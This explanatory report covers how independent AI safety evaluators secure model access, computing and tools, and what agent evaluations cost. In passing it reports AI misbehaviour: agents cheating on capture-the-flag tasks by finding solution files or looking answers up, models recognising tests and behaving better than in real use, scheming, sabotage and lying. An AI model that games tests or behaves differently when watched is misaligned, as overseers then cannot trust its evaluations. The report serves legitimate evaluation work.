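# How AI safety evaluators can secure independent access to computing and audit tools

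## What outside evaluators use and who supplies it

An AI evaluation is a structured test in which researchers give an AI system questions or tasks, record what it does and score the result. Some evaluations measure capabilities, such as whether a model can break into a computer network or help someone make a biological weapon. Others look for misbehaviour, such as lying or doing things nobody asked for, and still others test the safeguards meant to stop people from misusing the model.

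The developer, the company that trains and offers the model under test, runs many of these tests itself. An evaluator is an organisation outside the developer that tests its models or safeguards. An auditor also checks the developer's claims and practices against a standard. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that this requires deep and secure access to information that the developer does not publish. The paper supports involving outsiders partly because a developer's staff can share the same blind spots, and partly because the developer has a commercial interest in releasing on schedule.

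Outside tests are among the better evidence about a model's safety available to anyone outside its developer, but they do not certify the model as safe. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) judged the science too young for that in its 2024 *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. Evaluators and developers still told NPR much the same in September 2026, in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Outside evaluators run their tests largely on computers, models and software that belong to others.

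### Who the evaluators are

The field is small. Andrew Freedman, who heads the non-profit Fathom, put it to NPR at a few dozen organisations worldwide.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit that studies AI agents, which are models run inside software that lets them pursue a goal in a loop, use tools such as a web browser or a program that executes code, and choose their own next step. METR published an independent evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, conducted before the model's release. Donations pay for most of its work. It accepts no funding from AI companies, but it uses large numbers of free tokens from them. Tokens are the units of text, roughly word fragments, by which developers meter and charge for model use. Free or discounted use given in place of money is called credits. Transluce, another non-profit, uses philanthropic money to build open-source software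 for examining AI systems. Its *Fund Scalable Democratic Oversight of AI* says this is so that other evaluators can use publicly vetted tools.

Apollo Research used to belong in the same group. It tests models for scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that the developer did not intend. In January 2026, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was leaving its non-profit sponsor to become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. It has raised money from investors and is building products that monitor AI agents, while still running evaluations for developers. Much larger companies have entered the field too. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, whose staff will be embedded evaluators, meaning outsiders who work within a developer's premises or systems. They will have access similar to an employee's.

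Governments have their own institutes. The UK's AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, has been building a testing team since November 2023. The US equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Brundage and colleagues credit both institutes with finding pre-release safety problems that developers then fixed. Both countries belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a ten-member network of governments that published a guide for outside evaluators in July 2026.

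University researchers are the least defined group. Anka Reuel, a doctoral candidate at Stanford who works on AI evaluation, told NPR that academics can evaluate AI systems without joining a specialist organisation. Without an agreement with a developer, though, they have only the access the public has. Most outside assessments rely on public information and publicly available products, according to Brundage and colleagues.

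### One evaluation from start to finish

METR and AISI have both published the software they use to test whether a new model, acting as an agent, can break into a computer system, so readers can follow the work in some detail.

The evaluator first needs tasks. For this question AISI makes heavy use of "capture the flag" challenges, in which the agent has to find a piece of text hidden in a target computer. The network's guide, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), advises evaluators to write down why they are testing and exactly which capability they mean to measure before surveying existing tests. The guide formally excludes agent tests, but the network says many of its practices apply to them. AISI offers a free collection of more than 200 ready-made evaluations. A model trained on the answers to public tasks will score too high, so evaluators keep some tasks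 private. They also hold some back while preparing the test. As a starting point, the guide suggests using 70 to 80% of the items to find the prompts and settings that bring out the model's ability, and scoring it only on the rest. This stage mostly requires expertise, which comes from the evaluator's own staff and the people who write public tests.

Evaluators also need access to the model they are testing. In *Inspect Hawk*, METR describes its platform, on which the evaluator lists tasks, agents and models in one file. The software runs every combination through an evaluation harness, the program that gives a model its tasks, runs its actions, and records and scores the results. The harness sends the task to the model as text, and the model replies with text, such as a command to list the files on the target machine. If the developer keeps the model to itself, the model runs in the developer's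 data centres or in those of a cloud supplier, a company that rents out computing capacity, that the developer has licensed. The evaluator then has a key, a credential much like a password, rather than a copy of the model. METR's platform uses such keys to pass requests on to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's cloud service.

METR (2026) distinguishes ordinary keys to public models from more sensitive keys. The sensitive ones give access to unreleased models, models under government access restrictions, models without their production safeguards, or the hidden chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes before its answer and that developers withhold from ordinary users. The type of key affects what a test can find. If safeguards make a model refuse to attack the target, evaluators learn little about whether it could. Sensitive access also brings obligations. METR's *How We Protect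 Confidential Information* (2026) describes giving each unreleased model an animal codename and letting only the researchers on that evaluation generate or read its output.

The command to list files should not run on a machine that matters, so evaluators use a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the agent can reach. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* explains that the harness sits outside the sandbox. It sends the model's command in and returns the output to the model as text. The model replies with another command, and the loop continues until the agent finds the flag, gives up or reaches a limit. A rollout is one complete attempt by an agent at one task. AISI classifies isolation by which tools the agent may use, how hard it would be for the agent to escape onto the host machine, and what it can reach over the network. For high-risk tests, AISI recommends full virtual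 machines, which are separate simulated computers.

METR rents the machines for its sandboxes from Amazon Web Services, a cloud provider. The sandboxes can run on ordinary processors. The small installation that METR describes for newcomers turns off the pool of GPUs, the specialised processors that run AI models, because the model runs elsewhere.

A log records everything that passes between the model, the harness and the sandbox. NAAIMES wants evaluators to keep the full log, along with the model version, the company that served the model, the settings and the version of the test code, because nobody can reproduce the result without them. METR stores its logs with Amazon as well and loads the results into a database there. Evaluators also need to secure this storage. In May 2026 an outside security researcher told METR about a flaw in its public transcript viewer that could have let an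 attacker reach unpublished results, which mistakenly included some output from sensitive models. METR believes that no attacker obtained that output.

Capture-the-flag tasks are easy to score because a program can check whether the agent produced the right text. Open-ended tasks are harder, so evaluators often have a second model grade them using a marking scheme written by experts, after comparing its marks with those of human graders on a sample. Someone has to supply this second model, possibly the developer whose product is being tested. Even on a capture-the-flag task, an agent may produce the right text without solving the problem, by finding a solution file left in the sandbox or looking up the answer online. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Researchers therefore read transcripts to check for cheating, and use another model to scan them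 when there are too many to read.

Evaluators then repeat the test, because an agent that succeeds once may fail the next time. Its output can vary even when the model's randomness setting is zero, because of how the company serving the model groups incoming requests. NAAIMES recommends several trials for each item, and small runs to catch faults before the full one. Each repeat uses the model, the sandbox and often the judge again. Evaluation compute is the computing used to run the tested model, run the environment it acts in, and score the results.

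### Three supplies

The evaluator in this example depends on access to the model, general computing and tools, and some of their suppliers are much easier to replace than others.

Access to a closed model is the hardest resource to replace. The developer of a closed model does not release its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model responds, and nobody can run a copy without them. An evaluator that has a dispute with OpenAI cannot get GPT-5.6 Sol from Anthropic instead. A cloud supplier may offer a second place to buy access, but only if the developer has licensed it to serve the model, and the product may not be quite the same. NAAIMES warns that suppliers can serve one model with different limits on how much text it takes in, or in a compressed form that changes its abilities. Developers typically write individual contracts for access beyond what the public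 gets. Brundage and colleagues say that outsiders rarely see the terms and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of work done under these contracts.

Many firms rent out general computing, which means servers, storage and networks. An evaluator can also own this equipment, and METR's software can run a small evaluation on a researcher's own machine. Moving between suppliers still takes engineering work. For example, one installation of METR's platform sets up roughly 460 separate items on Amazon's cloud.

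Of the things evaluators need, tools are in the best supply, largely because a government paid for them. AISI released its evaluation harness, Inspect, as open-source software in May 2024, and METR built its own platform on top of it. Apollo Research tried Inspect for three months and then abandoned its in-house framework, citing features that would have taken it months to build. According to AISI, evaluators also need a safe place to run untrusted code, a way to manage and log API calls to model companies, and computing to host models. It observes that every team attempting serious evaluation has tended to build these from scratch. In 2026, AISI published its own methods, which it had worked on for two years, as an Engineering Playbook.

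### When the weights are public

Open-weight models change the first of the three supplies, because the developer publishes the weights and the evaluator can download them and run the model on hardware of its choice. The evaluator needs no key from the developer and no notice of a release date, and it can read the model's chain of thought. It can also keep the exact version and repeat the test years later. AISI hosts leading open-weight models for its evaluations.

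In exchange, the evaluator takes on the computing that the developer would otherwise have done. The largest open-weight models need many GPUs, and AISI's playbook has a separate part on reaching supercomputer scale for them. The evaluator pays by the GPU-hour (one hour's use of one specialised AI processor) instead of paying by the token or using credits. It is also responsible for running the model properly. A wrongly formatted prompt template or a bug in the serving software can make a model look weaker than it is, and NAAIMES considers this a particular risk for evaluators who host models themselves. It suggests comparing early results with the developer's reported scores.

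Open-weight models cannot replace closed ones, at least for questions about the most capable systems. In 2026, AISI tested both kinds on cyber tasks and found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been wider, at six to ten months, through most of 2025. An evaluator that wants to examine a new capability when it first appears will usually need access to the closed model, which requires the developer's cooperation.

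### Why money may not be enough

An evaluator with enough money can buy as many tokens of a public model as the developer is willing to sell. It needs the developer's agreement to test an unreleased model or one with its safeguards off, and the developer has reason to ask whether the evaluator can protect confidential information. METR has an outside security certification and strict internal barriers, and it hired a security lead in 2026. Attackers still targeted it in a sustained campaign that May, and METR suspects they may have wanted access to frontier models. A new evaluator would have to build similar protection before it held much sensitive information.

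Evaluators who have permission to test a model may still be unable to send it as many requests as they need. Developers cap how many requests a customer can send in a given time, and METR says its large runs on unreleased models regularly produce rate-limit errors, many of them spurious.

General computing has a similar obstacle even though many firms sell it, because cloud suppliers set quotas on new customers. METR warns in *Deploying Hawk on AWS* that a new Amazon account typically gets 4 virtual processors on one of the two services Hawk uses and 8 on the other. The standard installation needs about 9 and 10, so it fails partway through. Amazon can take days to approve a higher quota and often rejects requests from new accounts. METR offers a reduced setup that fits within the quotas, but it can run only one evaluation at a time.

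Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a group that studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its public release. An evaluator that opens its first cloud account when the notice arrives could spend a good part of that time waiting for Amazon to raise its quota.

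## How much computing an evaluation takes

Running one agent on one public test can cost anywhere from less than a dollar to several thousand dollars. Before starting, an evaluator can estimate most of the quantities that account for this difference.

### The cost formula

Cost = models × tasks × repeats × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price) + environment hours × hourly price + scoring + failed and pilot runs

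Multiplying the first three terms gives the number of rollouts. "Models" is the number of configurations under test, so a model tested with two sets of tools counts twice. "Repeats" is how many times each configuration attempts each task. Input tokens are the text the model reads during one rollout, and output tokens are the text it writes, including its reasoning. Developers commonly charge four or five times as much per token for output as for input.

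Environment hours measure how long the sandboxes run. They usually cost little, because most sandboxes need only ordinary processors, but they can make up much of the bill when a task requires the agent to train a model. Scoring covers the judge model and any human graders. The last term covers work the evaluator pays for but leaves out of its results, such as trial runs, crashed rollouts and rollouts on tasks that turn out to be faulty. An evaluator that hosts an open-weight model itself replaces the bracket with GPU-hours multiplied by the price per GPU-hour.

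Agents process far more tokens than they generate. The model keeps nothing in memory between steps, so the harness normally resends the whole conversation at each one. Suppose an agent takes 30 steps and each adds 2,000 tokens. The model processes 2,000 tokens at the first step, 4,000 at the second and 60,000 at the last, for a total of 930,000. Doubling the number of steps to 60 raises the total to about 3.7 million, nearly four times as many.

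Developers offer a discount on this rereading, called prompt caching. They store text the model has already processed and charge less when the model rereads it. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) gives Anthropic's prices for Claude Opus 4.7 in May 2026. A million tokens cost $5 as ordinary input, $6.25 to store for five minutes, $0.50 to reread from storage and $25 as output. If the invented agent writes 500 tokens at each of its 30 steps, its rollout costs about $5.03 without caching and $1.19 with it. Running one model on 100 tasks, five times each, would cost about $2,500 without caching and about $600 with it.

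### A leaderboard at $1.84 a rollout

Some of the best public cost figures for agent evaluations come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), on which Kapoor and colleagues run agents through nine benchmarks, or fixed sets of tasks, in areas such as coding, web navigation, science and customer service. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), Hugging Face's survey of published evaluation costs, reports that HAL spent about $40,000 on 21,730 rollouts with nine models. That averages about $1.84 for each rollout, or about $490 for each of the 81 combinations of model and benchmark. An independent reproduction by Ndzomga cost a similar amount, $46,000 for 242 agent runs.

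HAL ran each combination once. Running all of them eight times would take about 174,000 rollouts and bring the total to roughly $320,000.

The average is a poor guide to any particular test. Hugging Face collected these costs for putting one model or agent through one benchmark, pricing an hour on Nvidia's H100 processor at $2.50 and an hour on the older A10 at $1.50:

| Benchmark | What one evaluation covers | Cost |
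| --- | --- | --- |
| HELM (2022) | One language model, 42 sets of questions | $85 to $10,926 in token charges |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | One agent, 50 software problems | $4 to $1,600 |
| GAIA | One agent, general assistant tasks | $7.80 to $2,829 |
| RE-Bench | Seven AI research tasks of up to 8 hours | $140 to $840, for GPUs alone |
| The Well | One model design, trained on 16 scientific datasets | About $2,400 |
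| MLE-bench | One agent, 75 machine-learning competitions | About $5,500 |
| PaperBench | One agent, 20 research papers to replicate | About $9,500 |

Token prices explain part of the range in costs within a benchmark. Claude Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million input tokens when Gemini 2.0 Flash cost $0.10. The scaffold, the software that turns a model into an agent, explains another part. The Exgentic project spent $22,000 running different agent configurations on identical tasks. The most expensive configuration cost 33 times as much as the cheapest, and Hugging Face considers the choice of scaffold a main cause of that spread.

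Paying more did not reliably produce a better score. On Online Mind2Web, a set of 300 web tasks, one agent built on Claude Sonnet 4 cost $1,577 and completed 40%, while another built on GPT-5 cost $171 and completed 42%. On GAIA, an agent using OpenAI's o3 cost $2,828 and got 28.5% right, while a different agent cost $1,686 and got 57.6% right. Kapoor and colleagues also found that raising a model's reasoning effort lowered its accuracy in most of their runs.

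Given these results, someone choosing an agent to buy can pick a cheap setup. But an evaluator who wants to know what a model could do for a determined attacker needs the strongest setup, and has to pay to try several because they can't tell from the price which is strongest.

### When the agent needs its own GPUs

The more expensive benchmarks in the table have a larger environment term because the agent or the test procedure trains models. MLE-bench gives an agent 24 hours on an A10 GPU for each of 75 competitions. That takes 1,800 GPU-hours, or $2,700, excluding tokens. With the tokens used by o1-preview, an OpenAI model from 2024, one pass cost about $5,500. At that rate, three passes for each of six models would cost nearly $100,000.

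The Well, which involves no agent, tests each design for a scientific model by training it on 16 datasets, with five settings per dataset. Each training run takes 12 hours on an H100, so testing one design takes 960 GPU-hours, 80 times as much as training it once.

PaperBench shows that scoring can add substantially to the cost of an evaluation. An agent tries to replicate 20 machine-learning papers, at about $400 a paper in token charges, or $8,000 in total. A judge model then marks the attempts against 8,316 criteria. With the small o3-mini as judge, marking costs $66 a paper, or about $1,300 in total. With the larger o1, it would cost about $830 a paper, twice as much as the attempts themselves. OpenAI, which built PaperBench, also offers a version that checks the agent's code without running it. This version costs about $4,200 in total, including marking, but doesn't test whether the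 replication works.

### What repeats buy

How much a repeat helps depends on the question. If T is the number of tasks and R the number of repeats, the standard error of an agent's average score (the typical distance between the measured score and the true one) is roughly:

standard error = √((B + W/R) / T)

W is how much the result on a single task varies between attempts, and B is how much the agent's chance of success varies between tasks. Repeating each task reduces only the W part. An evaluator who cares only about these exact tasks can leave B out.

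Suppose a test has 100 tasks, and the agent has a 90% chance of success on half of them and a 10% chance on the rest. W, the variance between runs of the same task, is 0.09, and B, the variance between tasks, is 0.16. For these exact tasks, running each one once gives a standard error of 3 percentage points, and running each one eight times reduces it to about 1 point. If the evaluator wants to estimate how the agent would do on tasks of this kind in general, eight runs reduce the error only from 5 points to 4.1. Running 800 different tasks once each would take the same number of rollouts and reduce the error to 1.8 points, but someone would have to write 700 more tasks. Repeats are more useful for comparing two models on the same tasks, because both face the same difficulties and much of B cancels out.

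Evaluators can answer some questions only by repeating a test. An agent that will work unattended should succeed every time, and its average score is a poor measure of that. On τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, Hugging Face cites a fall from 60% success on one attempt to 25% when the agent had to succeed on all eight of eight attempts. If the agent had had an independent 60% chance of success on each attempt at every task, it would have passed fewer than 2% of tasks all eight times. The agent was therefore reliable on some tasks and erratic on others, which a single run would not have shown.

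Safety evaluators often look for rare behaviour, such as an agent sabotaging its task once in many attempts. If the behaviour does not appear in eight runs of a task, an evaluator can be 95% confident only that its rate is no higher than 31%. With 128 such runs, the limit falls to 2.3%. Ruling out a rate of one in a thousand takes about 3,000 runs without the behaviour, which would cost about $5,500 for a single task at HAL's average price. These figures assume that the runs are independent.

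*Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) measured the errors that can arise from taking only one answer per problem. The researchers gave Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, the same 200 mathematics problems twice, with no training in between and the randomness setting at zero. On the second run, the model failed nine problems it had previously solved and solved six it had previously failed, so 7.5% of the verdicts changed. A researcher comparing two versions of a model could have reported this as damage from training. When the researchers drew 128 answers per problem and used the success rate, only one verdict changed.

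They also tested the usual explanation for such changes, which is that requests are grouped. With 64 requests in progress at once, 16 of the 200 verdicts changed between passes. Sending them one at a time cut this to four. An evaluator therefore cannot make a single answer dependable just by sending requests one at a time. The control cost only $27, though it used a small model answering short questions.

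For agents, the same remedy costs far more, and HAL has paused testing new models while it works on reliability. However, spending $320,000 to run every task eight times is inefficient, because tasks that an agent almost always passes or fails vary little from run to run. After running each task once or twice, an evaluator could use most of its remaining runs on the tasks with uncertain results and any where one rare failure would matter.

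### Why agent tests are hard to shorten

Evaluators have greatly shortened static tests, in which a model answers a fixed list of questions and takes no actions. Running 30 models through HELM, a large collection of such tests, cost roughly $100,000 in 2022. Perlitz and colleagues then showed that 100 to 200 times less computing gave nearly the same ranking. Their method, Flash-HELM, runs a small test on every model first and uses more computing only on the leading models.

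Another method, tinyBenchmarks, estimates a model's score on the 14,000-question general-knowledge test MMLU from only 100 questions, with an error of about 2%. It relies on item response theory, a statistical technique from school examinations that uses past results to estimate how hard each question is and how well it separates strong candidates from weak ones. The evaluator keeps a few informative questions and infers the rest of the score. This works because many questions in a long test are redundant.

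For agents, the largest reduction Hugging Face reports is 2 to 3.5 times. Ndzomga kept only tasks that past agents had passed between 30% and 70% of the time, reasoning that tasks every agent passes or fails do not help rank them. Rankings held up even when the scaffold changed. The reduction is smaller than for static tests because most of the computing happens within each task. A static test question is a single short exchange, while an agent task may involve dozens of steps, and an evaluator cannot skip the middle of a rollout. Each rollout is also noisy, so a small set of tasks needs more repeats. There is no general way to shorten tests that train models, such as The Well.

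All of these methods are designed to preserve a ranking, but a safety evaluator usually needs to know whether a model has reached a dangerous level of capability, which may show only on tasks that no earlier model could do. Ndzomga's filter would discard those tasks. An evaluator could use the filter for routine comparisons between versions, but would still need to run the hardest tasks in full.

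### The bill for a more realistic test

Developers and outside evaluators use a tool called Petri to look for misbehaviour in AI models. One model, the auditor, invents a scenario and plays the user and the computer system, while the model under test responds. Capable models can often tell they are in a test, and may then behave better than they would in real use. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) tried to make the tests harder to recognise by using more computing for each of the auditor's moves.

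At every turn, the auditor drafts four versions of its next move and revises each twice, using criticism from a second copy of the model under test. Another copy compares the drafts in pairs and picks the one that looks most like real use. A turn with this refinement takes 32 model calls, compared with two for an ordinary turn (one to the auditor and one to the model under test).

To measure realism, the team showed each model under test one transcript from an audit and one from real use, and asked which was more realistic. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the audit in 10% of comparisons before refinement and 26% after. For GPT-5.5, the share rose from 1% to 6%. The models could therefore still tell the difference most of the time. An ordinary audit cost between $0.83 and $1.53, depending on the model, and a refined one cost between $19 and $34.

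Those higher figures exclude the cost of a caching mistake. The team's software put text that changed from call to call before the end of the cache, so on calls that criticised and compared drafts, the team repeatedly paid to store the conversation and almost never got the discount for rereading it. The refined audits actually cost between $30 and $79 each. The mistake roughly doubled the bill for both Claude models.

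Ahlqvist and colleagues estimate that the experiments in their paper cost about $200,000 in tokens at list prices. About $160,000 was for the refinement method, and the other $44,000 was for a second technique, which runs the model inside a real coding product such as Claude Code. Earlier versions and pilot runs of the refinement method, which do not appear in the paper, cost another $32,000, a fifth as much as the published refinement work. The team did not count development runs for the second technique, but it also ignored caching discounts for most of the experiments, so it probably paid less than these totals.

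Scoring took nearly half of the money. The realism comparisons cost about $92,000, against about $101,000 for producing the audits, because the team judged the same transcripts many times under different conditions. An evaluator that budgeted only for producing the audits would have had about half the money it needed. Anthropic, whose models were among those under test, provided most of the computing.

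The team also tested spending a similar amount on longer audits, in which the ordinary auditor could continue for 235 turns instead of 30 and explore several paths. These audits drew out more worrying behaviour than refinement did, but they were less realistic. On Sonnet 4.6, the most realistic path won 18% of comparisons, against 28% for refined audits of the same scenarios. An evaluator that mainly wants to find as many problems as possible would do better with longer audits. Refinement is worth paying for if the evaluator suspects that the model is behaving well because it has noticed the test.

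### Checks that cost very little

Plenty of useful evaluation work is cheap. Wang and colleagues built an agent that checks a benchmark for faults before anyone runs it, by reading each task's instructions, reference answer and scoring code. They sampled ten inspections from each of six benchmarks. The average cost was about $0.60 a task, and the averages for individual benchmarks ranged from $0.40 to $0.80. At those rates, checking a benchmark of 500 tasks would cost $200 to $400. Prompt caching lowers the cost because each inspection rereads hundreds of thousands of stored tokens at a tenth of the normal price.

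The agent inspected 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks and reported a major fault in 25.7% of them. Among safety and alignment benchmarks, the share was 42.2%. These figures are probably somewhat high, since people who reviewed 56 of the major faults fully agreed with 73% and at least partly agreed with 91%. Even so, a faulty task wastes every rollout run on it. If a quarter of the tasks in a $40,000 study were unusable, the evaluator would have wasted $10,000, and a few hundred dollars of checking per benchmark could have saved much of that.

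Evaluators could also save money by reusing rollouts that others have already run. Most groups publish a single score and don't share the logs, so the next group has to run the evaluation again. The EvalEval Coalition runs a project called Every Eval Ever, which converts logs from several harnesses, including AISI's Inspect, into one shared format. Hugging Face argues that using each expensive result just twice would save more than all the methods for shortening evaluations combined. Sharing results helps with public models and tasks, but it does little for an evaluator who has two weeks to test an unreleased model on private tasks.

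### When data or compute can replace access

An evaluator that cannot see inside a model might hope to compensate by asking it more questions, or by analysing the answers more thoroughly. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, developed a way to measure when this works. Their method has seven steps:

1. Choose what the audit should measure, such as how differently a model treats two groups of people.
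2. Choose how to score the auditor, such as the average error in its estimate.
3. Design a probe, a small neural network that turns what the auditor can see into a verdict. Train it on examples with known answers and keep other examples back to test it.
4. Choose which resources to vary, and the amounts of each.
5. Train and test the probe with every combination of those amounts.
6. Repeat this with different probe designs and keep the best score for each combination, so that a poor design does not look like a shortage of resources.
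7. Draw curves through the combinations that score equally well, like contour lines on a map. If a curve joins a point with much data and little access to one with little data and much access, the auditor can trade one for the other. If the curves run parallel to the axis for a resource, adding more of that resource does not help.

Only a researcher who already has full access and knows the right answers can do this, so it can inform rules and negotiations but is not a way to conduct an audit. The scores are minimums, since someone might find a better way to use the same resources.

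The study varies three resources: access, data and compute. Access starts with the model's final output, then adds the numerical scores behind it, and then the hidden layers, the intermediate stages of the network's calculation. Data is the number of queries. Compute is the size of the probe, which ranges from 500 to 200,000 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). Probes this small cost very little to run, so the study does not price cloud use, and its results on "compute" don't show how many GPU-hours an evaluator should buy. Its "data" is closer to the cost formula, because every query uses tokens.

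The first audit task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers with different gaps and gave the auditor 4 to 100 queries per estimate. With reasonably large probes, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. Larger probes reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, and deeper access by only 0.01 to 0.03. With 100 queries and a large probe, the auditor estimated the gap well using only the final outputs. The gap is calculated from average outputs, so the auditor mostly needs enough of them.

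In the second, the auditor had to catch a developer who sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input, chosen to make the substitution hard to spot. The researchers scored the probe from 0.5 (guessing) to 1 (perfect separation of honest and manipulated answers). An auditor who saw only the final prediction stayed at about 0.5, regardless of the number of queries or the size of the probe. On average, access to the score behind the prediction added 0.08, the last hidden layer 0.06 and the first hidden layer another 0.05. When the auditor could see more than the prediction, more queries helped, up to about 100 per model.

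The third task used four open-weight language models from Mistral, Google, Meta and Alibaba, with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The auditor had to decide whether a reply was a lie, after training on 100 to 3,000 labelled transcripts. Seeing the hidden layer closest to the output raised its score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. The auditor scored 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, and 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer, so thirty times as much data did not quite make up for one layer of access. With 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer, it scored 0.98. A probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. For Mistral's model, however, more data could compensate for not seeing the hidden layers.

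An evaluator studying the overall pattern of a model's outputs can therefore make up for limited access with more queries. It may do better to negotiate for a larger query allowance than for access to the model's internals, which developers guard closely. If the evaluator needs to know whether the developer is reporting those outputs honestly, more queries will not help without deeper access.

The evidence for this is still limited. Two of the three tasks used tiny classifiers with five inputs, and the contour maps plot the best of 64 runs on the test data, which inflates the scores. The lie detectors also did much worse on kinds of lie that were not in their training data. With full access and the most data, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. When the auditor could see hidden layers, adding more transcripts of the original kind of lie usually made the detectors slightly worse at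 detecting the other kinds.

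## How demand for evaluation changes over time

How much computing an evaluator uses in a year depends on how many models it tests, how many tests it runs on each, and how much computing each test takes. Multiplying these by the unit price, such as the price of a GPU-hour or a million tokens, gives its spending:

Annual spending = models × tests per model × compute per test × unit price

The four terms can move in different directions. In an invented example, an evaluator tests 1.5 times as many models as last year, runs 1.5 times as many tests on each, and uses three times as much computing per test, while the unit price of computing halves. It would use 6.75 times as much computing and spend about 3.4 times as much money. If it had budgeted only for the change in price, it would have expected its spending to halve.

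### More models and more tests

More models may need testing than developers release publicly. Brundage and colleagues point out that a developer keeps many versions at once, including checkpoints saved during training, previews for partners, versions tuned for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An evaluator that tests only the flagship product can miss a riskier system elsewhere in the company. Developers also change the software around a model. Adding a tool or loosening a filter can alter the risk a model poses, so evaluators can have new work even when the developer has done no new training.

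Evaluators may also need to test several versions of the same model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes tests with the developer's safety filters on, tests with them off, and tests of a "helpful-only" version that the developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests. Running all three would triple the number of configurations. Deeper access can offset some of this increase, because evaluators who can see the model's probabilities for each possible next token need fewer samples.

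The number of tests per model could grow much more if outside checks spread beyond AI developers. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) discuss licensed outside bodies that check whether an AI system meets set criteria. They argue that a finding should apply only to a particular version in a particular use. One company might use a model to draft emails and another might use it to screen job applicants, and perhaps only the second use would need a check. Demand would then depend on how many organisations use AI for sensitive work as well as on how many models developers release. However, this is a proposal, and most of the laws so far focus on large developers and catastrophic risks.

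The number of tests also rises as the evaluation sector grows, since each new evaluator tends to run its own. A shortage of people may limit the sector's growth before a shortage of computing does. Kalkar and colleagues write that the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with the staff of the leading AI companies and the evaluators those companies hire.

### Why spending can rise while prices fall

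Getting a given level of performance from an AI model has become much cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimated the cost of running three benchmarks on different models, using prices from April 2024 to November 2025. It multiplied the number of tokens each model used by the lowest price any supplier charged for that model. Among the models that gave the best score for their cost, the price of a fixed score fell by a factor of about 5 a year on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and about 12 a year on a set of competition mathematics problems. The estimate for SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems, was also about 5, but it rests on 13 data points, and its margin of error includes the possibility that the price did not fall.

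Over the same period, the cost of running the best-scoring model available rose by 3 to 18 times a year. Both trends can hold because small gains in the best score take a lot of extra computing. In Gundlach and colleagues' example, the price of computing falls tenfold, but improving performance by 1% takes a hundred times as much computing, so the new best result costs ten times as much as the old one. The upward trend is less certain because their samples contain only five to seven record-setting models per benchmark.

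The price of a fixed score falls because two terms of the demand formula fall. Better algorithms reduce the compute per test, by a factor of about 3 a year according to Gundlach and colleagues. Cheaper hardware and competition between suppliers reduce the unit price. For hardware, Gundlach and colleagues use an earlier estimate that the cost of a given amount of processing falls by about 30% a year.

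An evaluator gets the full benefit only when it can choose which model to run. It can switch to a cheaper judge model if that model grades as well, but it can't substitute a cheaper model for a new release it has to test. Across all the models Gundlach and colleagues examined, benchmark costs stayed level or rose. For some models, running SWE-bench Verified cost thousands of dollars.

Later evidence gives another reason not to budget for a steep fall in prices. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) compared the list prices of models with their estimated capability from January 2025 to July 2026. At constant quality, the price per token fell by about 40% a year, with an uncertainty range of about 10% to 59%. The prices of individual models barely moved. The fall came from new models that offered more capability at a similar price, and it came in steps, with two months accounting for half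 of it. Zhu found no fall between January and July 2026.

Zhu's 40% annual fall is much slower than the fivefold (80%) fall in Gundlach and colleagues' data, but Gundlach and colleagues follow the cheapest way to reach a given score, while Zhu averages over the whole market. Zhu also could not establish that the price of a completed task had fallen, but he measured token counts only once, in mid-2026, and applied them to all the earlier months. He notes that his data cannot test Emberson and Roodman's estimate that the cost of completing tasks has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. His figures also leave out discounts, so an evaluator with a negotiated price may have done better than the list prices suggest.

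Researchers also disagree about how long the higher costs of running leading models will last. The philosopher Toby Ord argued that reinforcement learning, a training method behind many recent gains, mostly helps models make good use of longer outputs, so the extra cost recurs with every use. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replied that the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls fast, and that there is little data on how this kind of training scales. Even if Epoch AI is right, an evaluator that tests each leading model before release pays the higher cost, because the saving goes to someone who runs the same tests a year later on a cheaper model of equal ability.

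### Release dates and test windows

An evaluator's work is concentrated around releases because evaluators must finish it between getting access to a model and their reporting deadline. Charnock and colleagues found that this period ranges from less than a week to more than 20 business days, and that some evaluators get no access before release. Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks developers that sign it to allow at least 20 business days for most model evaluations.

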